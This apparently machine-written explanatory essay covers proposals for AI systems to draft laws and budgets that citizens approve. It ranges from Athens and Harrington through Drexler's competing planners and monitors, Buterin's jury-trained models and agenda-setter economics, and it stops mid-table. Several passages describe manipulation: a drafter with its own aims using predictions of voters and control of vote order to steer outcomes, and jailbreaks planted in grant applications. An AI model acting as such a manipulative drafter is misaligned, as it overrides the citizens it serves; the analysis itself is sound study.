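# AI That Drafts and Citizens Who Decide: Separating Proposal from Approval in Democratic Government

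## What does it mean for AI to draft and citizens to decide?

Several proposals for democratic government would have an AI system draft laws, budgets or rules that only citizens could make binding. Suppose a town has to settle its bus budget for next year. The town council gives an AI system the accounts, the passenger counts and two thousand comments from residents, and asks it for a budget. The system drafts one that cuts two evening routes, adds a morning line to the hospital and raises the adult fare. The draft takes effect only if a majority of residents vote for it. Otherwise, last year's budget continues.

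The *drafting system* is the AI system together with its instructions and the material it works from. The residents hold an *approval vote*, in which citizens make a draft binding or reject it. This gives them *binding power*, the legal or practical ability to put a decision into force. Last year's budget is the *default outcome*, meaning whatever stays or comes into force if citizens reject the draft.

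Today the AI doing the drafting would almost certainly be a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce new text in answer to a written request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, introduced the public to the technology. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) point out in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that lawmakers use language to create legislation, leaders to justify it and citizens to argue about it, so a machine that handles language can be used at almost any point in the political process.

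### The steps of a public decision

The citizens' decision is a small part of the work on the bus budget. Someone also has to choose the question beforehand and run the buses afterward. The table lists the eight steps in the process and shows who does what in the basic design.

| Step | In the bus case | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | "What should the town spend on buses next year?" | Citizens or their elected council |
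| Gathering views | Two thousand comments become a summary | Citizens write them, the AI system sorts them |
| Drafting | The six-page budget | The AI system |
| Amending | Putting one evening route back | Citizens ask, the AI system rewrites |
| Explaining | A leaflet on what would change | The AI system, ideally with human checks |
| Voting | Yes or no | Citizens only |
| Enacting | The council publishes the approved budget | Officials, who must follow the vote |
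| Carrying out | New timetables and fares | Officials and the bus company |

The idea itself requires only two of the rows, the one where the AI system drafts and the one where citizens vote. A designer could fill in the others differently. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026), for instance, lists uses of AI that bring citizens in much earlier, such as a platform where people help identify the key issues of a bill, or a tool that lets them help set the agenda of a citizens' assembly.

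*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on AI stand-ins that represent individual citizens, argues that human involvement should go beyond final approval, and that citizens and institutions should also control how developers build the stand-ins, how the systems interpret information and what happens to their output. By that standard, the residents of the bus town have too little control. They comment at the start and vote at the end, but for most of the time in between they have to take on trust what happened to their comments.

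Approval votes can use procedures that many democracies already have. In a *referendum*, the electorate votes directly on a measure. In a *citizens' initiative*, a proposal from outside government goes to a popular vote if it gathers enough signatures, so citizens choose the question as well as the answer. A *citizens' assembly* is a group of citizens, picked by lot, who study a question and then either make a recommendation or decide. An assembly that only recommends has no binding power, and neither does the electorate in an advisory referendum, because the legislature can ignore the result.

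### Athens, Harrington and Rousseau

The split between preparing a decision and making it is about as old as democracy. In fourth-century Athens, the Assembly was a mass meeting open to adult male citizens. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, it could vote only on questions that had gone first to the Council and then onto the official programme, and a citizen who carried a motion by any other route risked prosecution. The Council had 500 members, fifty from each of ten tribes, chosen by lot for one-year terms. According to Blackwell's *Athenian Democracy* (2003), its main job was to prepare the Assembly's agenda by passing preliminary decrees.

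Hansen (1981), in *Initiative and Decision*, argues that, as a general principle of the Athenian state, no body could both start business and settle important matters. Hansen also lists exceptions. The Council could pass decrees on routine matters and impose small fines. The Assembly could order the Council to put a subject on the next agenda, which gave voters a way to raise subjects the Council preferred to avoid.

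The Council did not always write the text that became binding. Blackwell describes an inscription about merchants from Citium, in Cyprus, who wanted land in Athens for a temple of Aphrodite. The Council sent their request to the Assembly with no recommendation. There, a citizen called Lykourgos proposed granting the land, and the people agreed. In another case, a councillor called Apollodorus got the Council to ask the people whether surplus public money should go to the army or to public spectacles. The law already assigned it to the army in wartime, and the Assembly voted unanimously to leave it there.

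So an Athenian voter could listen to several speakers and then vote on wording that one of them had come up with on the spot. The residents of the bus town get six finished pages. In this respect they are closer to the citizens of Sparta, whose assembly mainly ratified what the elders and magistrates brought to it and may not have debated at all.

Cammack (2018), however, finds in *Deliberation in Ancient Greek Assemblies* that Greek writers nearly always described the speakers as advising and the listening crowd as deliberating. By this account, citizens who never spoke did their part by thinking and then voting. If Cammack is right, citizens can deliberate on a law without helping to write it. But Athenian listeners could hear anyone who wished to speak, and a single AI draft with a single AI explanation would be a poor substitute for that.

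Athens also held its drafters accountable. The Foundation of the Hellenic World notes that a decree began with the name of the council member who had proposed it. Councillors were scrutinised before they took office and audited afterwards. Hansen contrasts the proposer, who was personally responsible for what he put forward, with the anonymous mass of voters, who were not responsible to anyone. Nobody can audit a language model in that sense or take it to court, so somebody else would have to answer for its drafts, presumably whoever runs it. The basic design does not specify who would be responsible.

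The Athenian tradition also treated prior drafting as a way to restrain the voters. Plutarch credits the lawgiver Solon with creating an earlier council, of four hundred, and ordering that nothing reach the Assembly before the council had deliberated on it. In Plutarch's account, Solon saw that the people were growing bold and hoped that two councils, like two anchors, would steady the city and keep the people quieter.

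The best-known argument for separating proposal from approval comes from *Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), by the English republican James Harrington, who illustrates it with two girls sharing a cake. One divides it and the other chooses a piece, so the divider cuts evenly, knowing the other girl would take the bigger piece. For Harrington, dividing corresponds to debating, which means distinguishing options that look alike and weighing the reasons for each, and choosing corresponds to resolving. Among any twenty men, he supposes, about six will be wiser than the rest. These six should form a senate that debates and proposes, but its decrees are only advice, not law, and the other fourteen make the choice.

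Harrington will not let the six both propose and choose, because they have the wisdom of the commonwealth but not its interest. A girl who both cut the cake and chose the piece might as well keep all of it. He adds a third body, the magistracy, which carries out the laws and answers to the people for how it does so. In Athens, by contrast, the Council and the magistrates who prepared decisions also carried them out. Since a whole nation is too large to assemble, Harrington has a representative body choose, rather than the citizens themselves.

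Harrington's cake argument applies less well when an AI system takes the senate's place. The girl who cuts the cake divides it fairly because she gets whichever piece the other girl leaves. A drafting system gets no share and doesn't live with the results, such as late buses. It therefore has no stake that would tempt it to cheat the residents, but it also lacks the one incentive that Harrington relied on to keep the divider honest. The people who own or instruct the system may well have a stake. The residents also have less choice than the second girl, who can take either piece, because they can only choose between one draft and the default outcome. If the first girl could offer a single slice or nothing, she would have no reason to cut the cake in half.

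In *The Legislator*, a chapter of his *Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau asks who could discover the best rules for a nation. He imagines a superior intelligence that sees all human passions and feels none of them, which sounds much like what some people now hope for from AI. Rousseau concludes that even such a drafter has no right to legislate. A law must express the general will, which is roughly what the citizens want as a body and for the common good. Nobody can know whether the drafter's will agrees with it until the people have voted freely. He holds that the people could not give away their right to legislate even if they wanted to. His model is Lycurgus, who resigned the throne of Sparta before he gave the city its laws.

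Later in the chapter, the lawgiver has no power to compel anyone, and Rousseau thinks he cannot argue his case either, since ordinary people will not follow it. So the lawgiver claims that the gods sent the laws. Rousseau calls this an authority capable of "persuading without convincing", and on the whole he admires it. It lets a drafter with no vote and no force get his laws through anyway. A town hall might do the same today by telling residents that the computer has already weighed all the evidence.

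### Why people want this now, and what worries them

Much of the appeal of AI drafting is practical. Most residents have jobs and families, and few will spend an evening studying depreciation schedules for buses. Even a short rule has to fit with existing rules. Drafting takes lawyers and accountants, whom a town hall already employs but a group of residents with a petition would have to pay. A language model can produce a draft in minutes, and then another that restores the evening bus routes.

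AI can also help with the steps before and after drafting. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a paper on how governments consult citizens on AI policy, argues that language models can quickly summarise large amounts of public comment and help people understand technical language. Summerfield and colleagues add that large face-to-face assemblies are expensive and slow to organise.

These are mostly arguments about speed and cost, but a fast summary can be a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues warn that summaries by language models may omit essential details or distort what people meant. In the bus town, a night nurse's comment that she cannot get home without the 11.40 may be reduced to "some residents value evening services". She can still vote no, but by then her reason is no longer part of the process, and other voters may never hear it.

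The larger worry is that a body without a vote may still steer the result. Political scientists call this *agenda-setting power*, the influence that comes from choosing what people vote on, in what words and in what order. The six-page draft combines the new hospital line with the cuts to evening buses, so a resident who wants the first has to accept the second. What happens if the draft is rejected also matters. If a no vote means keeping last year's budget, people who need the evening buses can keep them by voting no. But if a no vote means no buses at all from January, many of the same people would vote yes to the same draft. Researchers have used formal models to quantify this kind of power, and it can be large.

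### Arrangements that look similar

Some designers would give each citizen an AI agent that votes in the citizen's place. Citizens would then no longer cast the approval vote themselves, and by Rousseau's argument they could not hand it over even if they wanted to.

Other projects have tried to put AI into office. A candidate called AI Steve stood for the British parliament in Brighton Pavilion in 2024, and in September 2025 Albania appointed an AI system, Diella, as a minister to reduce corruption in public procurement. Unlike a drafting system, a minister can, at least on paper, make decisions that bind people.

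Much more often, an official or legislator uses AI to help write a text, which the official or the legislature then approves. Citizens have no say beyond their vote at the next election. This may be a sensible way to work, but it relies on a few professionals to catch problems in a draft, whereas the town in the bus example relies on its voters. A town clerk might use the same software as that town to draft a bus budget, then edit it and take it to the council for a vote, without residents ever voting on it.

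## Which designs have been proposed?

Proposals for separating drafting from deciding vary in how much of the work they would give to AI, and some would give it none. Five details are enough to compare them: who sets the question, who drafts the answer, who may amend the draft, who approves it, and what happens if it is rejected. Few published proposals specify all five, as the bus town's arrangement does. Most make clear who approves the draft, but many leave out who may amend it or what happens after a rejection.

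### Drafting and deciding without AI

Ireland already separates proposal from approval, with people in every role. In 2016 its parliament set up a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a judge as chair, and gave it a list of questions, including one about the Eighth Amendment, a 1983 clause in the constitution that banned abortion in nearly all cases. The members listened to doctors, lawyers and campaigners over five weekends, then recommended a new clause that would let parliament legislate on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendation, the government drafted an amendment and parliament passed it. In May 2018 voters approved it by about two to one.

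The assembly's recommendation was not binding. The Irish constitution can change only with the voters' consent, so a no vote in the referendum would have left the 1983 clause in place.

The government, though, writes the amendment that voters see. A later assembly, on gender equality, recommended in 2021 that the state should have to take reasonable measures to support care. This would have replaced a 1937 passage about mothers' duties in the home. The government's amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. In March 2024 nearly three-quarters of voters rejected it, and the 1937 passage stayed. Voters might also have rejected the assembly's stronger wording, which was not on the ballot.

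Bouricius (2013), in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, proposes giving that middle stage to citizens too. His scheme divides lawmaking among several bodies whose members are chosen by lot, a method called sortition. In newDemocracy's summary of the scheme, *Multi-Body Sortition*, an Agenda Council decides which topics need new laws. Its members are chosen by lot from people who are interested, and they are paid a salary for three-year terms. Some of the other bodies are permanent, like a legislature, and some are temporary, like a jury.

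Bouricius explained the later steps in a 2018 online discussion of Cammack's work on Greek assemblies. Anyone can offer a raw proposal. A group chosen by lot then debates and refines the proposals, looking for versions that leave more people better off. Finally, a separate, larger group listens to the arguments in silence, like the crowd Cammack describes, and votes in secret. Another participant objected that nobody had ever tried the scheme.

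In Bouricius's design, a sample of citizens casts the final vote, whereas in Ireland's the whole electorate does. Most people would have no vote on most laws and would have to trust that a group resembling them had listened properly. Bouricius suggests a country could start with a small addition to its existing system, or go as far as replacing one or both elected chambers.

### Competing AI drafters

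The engineer Eric Drexler proposes a similar division of labour to solve a different problem, which is how people can use superhuman AI systems without giving any of them control. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he bases his method on how large institutions already work. At a space agency, for example, nobody understands a whole mission. Planning teams prepare alternatives, decision-makers choose one, operational units carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and monitors report what goes wrong. Drexler calls this pattern an "agency architecture", and he would put AI systems into most of its roles.

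Several models would compete to write plans and find faults in one another's. People would choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that point out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems, each with limited authority and resources, would then carry out parts of the chosen plan, while others assessed the results so that people could revise both the plan and its aims. In the bus town, models might draft three rival budgets, a model might search each one for hidden costs, and residents might pick a budget after reading the criticisms.

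Drexler argues that the system's safety doesn't depend on any single part being trustworthy. Planners, critics and monitors have opposed jobs, and he would build them from different models, so they would have trouble cooperating against the people they serve. But in an earlier version of the idea, he notes that the architecture describes roles and relationships rather than the systems that fill them. A town with a small budget could give every role to copies of one model, and the critic might then miss the same problems as the planner.

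*The open agency model*, the post that contains this earlier version, adds a rule that voters could also use. Plans must exist outside the model in a form people can interpret, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. A commenter replied that written plans are not enough and that developers should also use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The rule is still helpful to a resident reading a bus budget, if checking a plan is easier than writing it.

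Drexler leaves out democracy. He calls the humans "decision-makers", a term that could describe a board of directors or a general as well as an electorate. He also doesn't settle who gives the planners their task. The structure could serve a town's residents, but only if someone decided to give them the top role.

*AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, a February 2025 essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, proposes that people make a small number of carefully considered judgements and AI systems make a much larger number of decisions that fit them. Any AI, or any person working with one, can compete to make these decisions. People run a simple set of rules that rewards the entrants whose decisions best match the human judgements.

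One of his examples is dividing money among open-source software projects. There are far too many for a committee to assess, so a human jury compares a few of them. Anyone can submit a model that assigns a share to every project, and the models that come closest to the jury's answers determine the rest. In the bus town, a panel of residents might answer perhaps a dozen questions, such as whether the hospital line is worth more than the late bus, and by how much. The model that best predicted their answers would then set the remaining fares and timetables.

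Buterin argues against putting one model at the centre because an institution meant to last needs rules that people can inspect and that favour nobody in advance. A large language model is too complicated to inspect, and its training has already given it leanings. In an open market, another model can replace one that turns out to be biased without any change to the rules. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* quotes his warning that if a single AI hands out funding, applicants will fill their applications with jailbreaks, text that tricks a model into dropping its instructions.

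Under the market design, unlike in the bus town, nobody votes on the finished budget. The jury judges only a sample, and the rest takes effect on the basis of that sample. This is probably tolerable for thousands of small grants that no voter would look at. It is harder to accept for a criminal law, because someone could go to prison under a clause the jury never saw.

Buterin writes largely about *decentralised autonomous organisations*, or DAOs, which are groups that manage shared money through votes recorded on a blockchain. Voting power in a DAO usually depends on how many digital tokens a member holds. Fortune (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, notes that a small group of large holders often determines the results. A design's success in a DAO is therefore not evidence that it would work among equal citizens.

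### Choosing among finished texts

A group of citizens can also choose among drafts that other people have written. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier 2026) proposes this for AI constitutions, the documents in which developers set out the values and rules their models should follow. Companies now write these documents without formal democratic oversight. Under the proposal, a People's AI Constitution Council would select three of the drafts. Its 100 members would be Americans chosen at random to be representative of the country. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

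Council members would serve for two years, after a three-month course on AI. They would select constitutions but not draft them. AI companies, a few research organisations and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures could submit one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would check each submission for missing key parts and undue risks, and evaluate how models trained on it behaved. If AI changed so much that a constitution became inadequate, CAISI could recall the Council and suggest amendments. Each later Council could keep, amend or replace the texts it inherited.

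Frazier stresses that CAISI would not select the constitutions. It would still have considerable influence, because it would probably also play a central part in compiling the material members use to learn about AI. A member who learns about AI only from CAISI's course, and then reads its analysis of each text, may find it hard to disagree with CAISI. The companies would benefit too. Because there would be three winners, a company whose own constitution made the list could adopt that one and ignore the others. It could also decline the contracts, though Frazier expects that few companies would.

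He leaves open what would happen if the first Council found no submission acceptable. It might have to choose three anyway, or government agencies might go on buying models as they do now. A company that expected the second outcome might prefer that the Council not reach agreement.

In an ordinary popular vote, the choice is narrower still. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), point out that most ballot measures offer a yes or a no to one precisely worded proposal. A popular idea can fail because of a mistake in the wording, and its supporters may then wait years for another vote. Legislators, by contrast, can bargain, rewrite the bill and vote again. The Irish vote on care may have failed for this reason, although the result alone can't prove it.

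Schneier and Sanders expect AI to loosen this in stages. An AI assistant could explain measures to voters more briefly than today's nonpartisan guides, which often spend several dense pages on each question. Ballots could then carry far more measures, perhaps hundreds. In a later stage, which they consider far more speculative, an AI proxy that had learned a voter's preferences could answer for the voter. Officials could consult these proxies continuously and offer them many options. They also expect that AI systems could eventually propose legislative language.

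The assistant alone would not remove the rigidity, because residents who vote on two hundred bus measures are still saying yes or no to fixed wording. Most of the flexibility that Schneier and Sanders describe comes from the proxies, and at that stage voters no longer cast their own votes. A modest alternative is to have a drafting system write three versions of the budget and let residents rank them. Residents would have more to read, but they would still make the choice themselves.

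### When AI votes as well

The usual reason given for letting AI vote is that citizens have limited attention. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) argues that direct democracy is unworkable in a large society because citizens don't have time to vote on every law, let alone form an opinion on each one. She proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that reflects their political views and priorities. The agents would read every legislative proposal and vote on it. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents and step in on matters they cared about.

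Buterin made a similar proposal in February 2026, a year after his steering wheel essay. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that he sees limited attention, not ideology, as the core weakness of both DAOs and democratic systems. According to CoinDesk (2026), he wants personal AI agents to handle routine votes and refer only key issues to their owners. Since generative AI can flood a forum with low-quality proposals, he would also let agents bet on which proposals will be accepted. Agents that bet well would earn money, and flooding the forum would become expensive.

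He still calls it dystopian for AI to become the government, but he sees his design as different because each agent would belong to one person. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, another piece by Schneier and Sanders, supports the same distinction, arguing that AI should empower individuals instead of automating the decisions of a central authority. Having their own agent gives citizens some protection against local government, but much less against the agent's mistakes if nobody checks its work.

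In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested a public website of the same name, where AI agents take part in discussions for their users. Users can stay away from the discussions, unlike participants in the Habermas Machine, an earlier AI mediator that drafts statements for people who take part themselves. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. From time to time it looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion in the user's name. It also ranks statements that agents have proposed as common ground, and can add one of its own. A voting rule, the Schulze method, then compares the statements in pairs and picks a winner.

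The opinions that agents wrote alone were fairly similar to each other. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion. Opinions from unsupervised agents averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive. The agents may have given the model's usual answer instead of the user's. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview probably already have firmer views.

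Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. So a town probably could not solve the problem by letting residents choose their own supplier.

Users could correct anything their agent had written, and the site would recalculate the winner at once. It also sent them a weekly email about the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent, 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the scheme is for people too busy to take part, and checking an agent's work also takes time.

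The winning statements were also far from being law. Two language models graded the winners of ten discussions on how ready they were to put into practice, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy, and their average grades were 2.2 and 1.5. A single model that wrote from the same opinions, with instructions to be specific, scored higher, at 3.9 and 2.9. But the two judges gave conflicting results on how well it represented people. When they compared its statements with a plain baseline from each agent's point of view, one judge chose its statements in 26 per cent of the clear verdicts and the other in 87 per cent. Because both judges were language models, the study does not show which one the users would have agreed with.

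Even an accurate agent would leave people doing less of their own deliberation. Schneier and Sanders argue that people form political preferences by learning, talking and arguing, rather than already having them for an AI to find, and that they may lose this ability if proxies argue for them. Low and colleagues likewise point out that deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, while on Habermolt most of it happens among agents. Users might still reconsider after reading the winning statement, but Low and colleagues could not measure whether they did.

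Lavi concedes that people who are asked only for opinions, with no responsibility for the results, may answer on a whim, and she would protect basic principles with procedures that are harder to change. She is less convincing on privacy. She suggests that voters may no longer need anonymity once political power is spread widely, but a secret ballot also protects people from their employers and relatives, and they would still need that protection. She worries most that leaders would have to build the system and then give up power to it. Her only answer is a bet that a model has at least some chance of being adopted if it exists.

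Letting agents approve proposals for residents weakens the separation of proposal from approval more directly, because it removes the human check. If a drafting system writes the bus budget and the residents' agents approve it, the budget could become binding without any resident having read it. If the agents also tend to produce similar judgments, two thousand approvals may amount to little more than one model approving another's draft.

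### Advisory and binding designs

A proposal can involve many citizens and still leave the decision with someone else. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) devised a scale called the Democracy Levels, which measures how much decision-making power has moved from a *unilateral authority*, a body that can act without anyone's approval, to a democratic process. They wrote it for companies and regulators that make decisions about AI, but it also fits a town council.

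| Level | What it would mean for the bus budget |
|---|---|
| 0 | The council decides alone |
| 1 | Residents make recommendations, and the council uses them as it likes |
| 2 | Residents produce a complete budget, which takes effect unless the council amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| 3 | The residents' budget is binding and the council cannot veto it, as long as it is feasible and within the residents' remit |
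| 4 | A binding process starts automatically under set conditions, for example every autumn |
| 5 | Residents also control when and how such processes run, through bodies that check one another |

Ovadya and colleagues apply the scale to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In 2023 Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI system. It removed duplicates, altered the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one clause in training a model it released. The researchers place this exercise at level 1, because the public informed the decision but the company made it. It could have reached level 3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result.

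A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only inform the company, which puts them at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against moving up the levels too quickly, because a binding vote by badly informed people commits everyone to a poor decision.

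By this measure, the Irish assembly is at level 1. The binding referendum that follows comes close to level 4, because every constitutional amendment that parliament passes must go to the voters. Frazier's Council, with its two-year cycle, would also be near level 4 for federal purchasing, but it could not compel a company that gave up federal contracts. Bouricius's scheme could reach level 5 if the bodies chosen by lot also controlled the procedure. Habermolt's statements are not binding and reach level 1 only if some authority takes them into account. Drexler's architecture cannot be assigned a level until someone specifies who decides.

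The bus town is hard to place on the scale. From level 2 upward, Ovadya and colleagues expect the democratic process to produce the complete decision as well as approve it. The town's residents have the binding vote of level 3, but an AI system wrote the six pages they vote on. They can reject the proposal but have little control over what it says. A set of questions that accompanies the levels does address this difference, because it covers representation in proposing decisions separately from representation in making them.

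The table lists the five facts for each design. "Not stated" means the proposal does not specify the fact, and "implied" means the fact follows from the rest of the proposal.

| Design | Who sets the question | Who drafts | Who may amend | Who approves, and with what force | What happens on rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly and referendum | Parliament | The government, after the assembly's recommendation | Parliament | The electorate; binding | The constitution stays as it is |
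| Multi-body sortition | An Agenda Council chosen by lot | Anyone who wishes | A separate group chosen by lot | A further group chosen by lot; binding | Existing law continues (implied) |
| Agency architectures | Not stated | Competing AI models | Not stated, though plans change with results | Human decision-makers, not necessarily citizens; binding (implied) | People discard the plan; the next step is not stated |
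| AI as engine, humans as steering wheel | The people who run the mechanism (implied) | Any AI, or a person working with one | Anyone, by entering a rival model (implied) | A human jury judges a sample; the rest takes effect without a vote | The model loses influence to its rivals |
| People's AI Constitution Council | Fixed in advance: which three constitutions? | AI companies, research organisations, or members of the public with 100,000 signatures | The Council, sometimes at CAISI's suggestion | 100 citizens chosen by lot; binding on federal purchasing, not on companies | Not stated for the first Council |
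| Ballot initiatives with AI help | The initiative's sponsors (implied) | The sponsors; eventually perhaps AI | Not stated | Voters or, more speculatively, their AI proxies; binding | Sponsors try again at a later ballot; not stated for menus of options |
| One person, one bot | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Each citizen's AI agent, unless the citizen steps in; binding | Not stated |
| Personal voting agents in DAOs | Members who submit proposals (implied) | Members, with or without AI (implied) | Not stated | Members' AI agents, with key issues left to the members; binding (implied) | Not stated |
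| Habermolt | Whoever opens the discussion | Users' AI agents | Users edit their own agent's texts; agents add rival statements | Users' AI agents, by ranking; not binding | No vote to reject; a new statement can overtake the winner |

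## How much power does a drafter have if it has no vote?

Delegates from Puerto Rico and Guam can introduce bills in the US House of Representatives but have no vote on final passage (Gersbach, *Propose or Vote*, 2025). The right to propose gives them little power, since hundreds of other members have it too. But in the bus town, only the drafting system makes proposals, and residents can either accept its budget or keep last year's. Economists have modeled this situation since the 1970s, and in their models a drafter with no vote can pull the result far from what most voters want.

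### One draft and one default

The basic model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), in which one body, the *setter*, has a monopoly on proposals. Economists at the time usually assumed that public spending would match the wishes of the *median voter*, the voter with as many others on one side as on the other when positions are ranked on a single scale. They reasoned that when two candidates compete for votes, the one closer to the median wins. That competition is absent when only the setter can make proposals.

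Suppose the town is deciding only how much to spend on buses, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each resident has a favourite figure and likes a budget less the further it is from that figure. The median voter wants 50. The default outcome is 20. The drafter wants as much spending as it can get, up to 100.

The median voter wants to spend 50, which is 30 points from both the default of 20 and a draft of 80. She accepts any draft from 20 to 80, since Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes. Everyone who wants more than 50 also prefers 80 to 20, and together with her they make a majority. So the drafter proposes 80, and it passes. The vote keeps the drafter from getting the 100 it wanted, but the town still spends 30 points more than the median voter wanted, and she is no better off than if the draft had failed.

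With a default of 45, the same drafter gets only 55, because the median voter's favourite figure is 50 and she will go only as far above it as the default is below it. With a default of 0, the drafter gets all 100. If the default is 50 or more, no draft above it can pass. Romer and Rosenthal write that "the worse the status quo, the greater this threat", meaning that the drafter can get more when the default is further below what the median voter wants.

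Most voters may therefore be better off if officials can impose a modest tax without asking them than if every tax needs their approval. When every tax needs approval, a no vote means no money at all, and officials can use that prospect to get a large budget through. Romer and Rosenthal also had doubts about "zero-base" budgeting, a reform that the US Congress was then considering. It would have made programmes justify their whole budget every few years, to get rid of waste. They thought the threat of a zero budget might help an agency if people needed the programme it ran.

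In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. If a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size shouldn't depend on the state of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve. If it is bad enough and the department offers only an expensive replacement, voters will approve it even though they would all have preferred a cheaper one.

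The arithmetic of the 0 to 100 scale depends on residents disliking overspending and underspending equally. If they don't, the drafter may need to satisfy someone other than the median voter. In the bridge example, the deciding voter changes several times as the old bridge improves.

### What prediction adds

Romer and Rosenthal's first model assumed a setter who knew exactly what voters wanted. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), they also considered a setter who is unsure who will turn out to vote. This uncertainty makes the setter more cautious, and the bus example shows by how much.

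Suppose the drafter knows only that the median voter's preferred figure is equally likely to lie anywhere from 40 to 60. The default is still 20, and each extra point of spending is worth the same to the drafter. A draft of 60 is sure to pass, because even a median voter at 40 is as close to 60 as to 20. A draft of 80 passes only if the median is at least 50, which happens half the time. Otherwise the town spends 20, so spending averages 50. A draft of 70 passes three times in four and averages 57.5. Any draft above 60 yields less on average than 60 does, so the drafter proposes 60.

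A drafter who knows the median exactly can fit the draft to it. It proposes 60 when the median is 40, 80 when the median is 50 and 100 when the median is 60, and each draft passes. Its average is 80, which is 20 points more than the cautious drafter gets, and the voters are worse off as a result. If the median voter wants 60, the cautious drafter happens to propose that, while the well-informed one gets her to accept 100.

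Partial knowledge also helps the drafter. If a poll revealed only whether the median was above or below 50, the drafter could safely propose 80 if it was above and 60 if it was below, which would raise its average to 70. A second attempt would also raise the average to 70, because the drafter could try 80 first and fall back on 60 if that failed. This assumes residents don't reject the first draft in the hope of a better one. Romer and Rosenthal likewise concluded that a setter with several attempts would plan a series of successively lower proposals.

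A drafting system that could model voters well might therefore be a stronger agenda setter than any human official. It can already learn something about where residents stand from two thousand comments. With a *preference model*, which predicts how a given person would rate or rank texts that the person has not seen, it could test many drafts on simulated residents before anyone voted. This ability is a danger to voters only if the system's aim differs from theirs. If its only aim were to find the budget residents liked best, it would propose 50 when the median was 50, and better information would make its proposals more accurate.

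The drafter may also know more than voters do about the default. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) studies a drafter who alone knows for certain what will happen if the proposal fails. Voters then have to use the proposal as a clue. An unexpectedly expensive bus budget might mean that the drafter favors high spending, or that a no vote would be worse than voters think. In the bus town, the system that writes the budget also writes the leaflet about it, so residents may depend on the drafter to tell them how bad the default is.

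### Choosing the order of the votes

A drafter that can put several options to the vote has another source of power. Suppose the town can afford only one of three improvements, and its three districts, which have equal numbers of voters, rank them as follows.

| District | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Lower fares | Hospital line | Evening buses |
| Centre | Hospital line | Evening buses | Lower fares |
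| South | Evening buses | Lower fares | Hospital line |

North and Centre prefer the hospital line to evening buses. Centre and South prefer evening buses to lower fares. North and South prefer lower fares to the hospital line. This is a *majority cycle*. Each district's ranking is consistent, but whichever option the town picks, two of the three districts prefer a different one.

If the town votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines the result. A drafter can get the hospital line chosen by putting evening buses against lower fares first. Evening buses win that vote, then lose to the hospital line. Whichever pair the town votes on first, the option left out of that vote wins.

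Residents of South could defend themselves by thinking ahead. They can see that their favourite, evening buses, would win the first vote and then lose to the hospital line, which they like least. So they vote for lower fares in the first round, and lower fares then beat the hospital line. But a drafter that expects this can put lower fares against the hospital line first and save evening buses for the final vote. Residents now see that lower fares would lose the final vote to evening buses, while the hospital line would win it. Their first vote is really a choice between evening buses and the hospital line, and a majority prefers the hospital line.

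In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result about votes on two or more issues at once. Suppose voters judge each package by how close it is to their ideal, and no package beats or ties every other in a majority vote. A setter can then lead voters from any package to any other through a series of majority votes, even to one that almost everyone dislikes. With several issues, an unbeaten package rarely exists. On a single scale this can't happen, because a majority prefers the median voter's position to any other.

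McKelvey's setter has to know what voters want and be able to hold as many votes as necessary. The voters also have to be shortsighted, meaning that they compare each proposal with the current default and ignore what the setter might propose next. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) stresses this assumption. After McKelvey, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found that voters who look ahead limit a setter who has to announce the whole series of proposals in advance.

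When Ali and colleagues let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the last result, most of that limit disappears. A variation on the bus town shows how. Each district now has 30 hours of bus service a week and cares only about its own hours. The drafter wants to cut the total as far as it can. It can put three drafts to a vote, one after another, before the budget year begins, and each draft that passes becomes the new default.

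| | North | Centre | South | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| After the first vote | 31 | 31 | 0 | 62 |
| After the second vote | 32 | 0 | 1 | 33 |
| After the third vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
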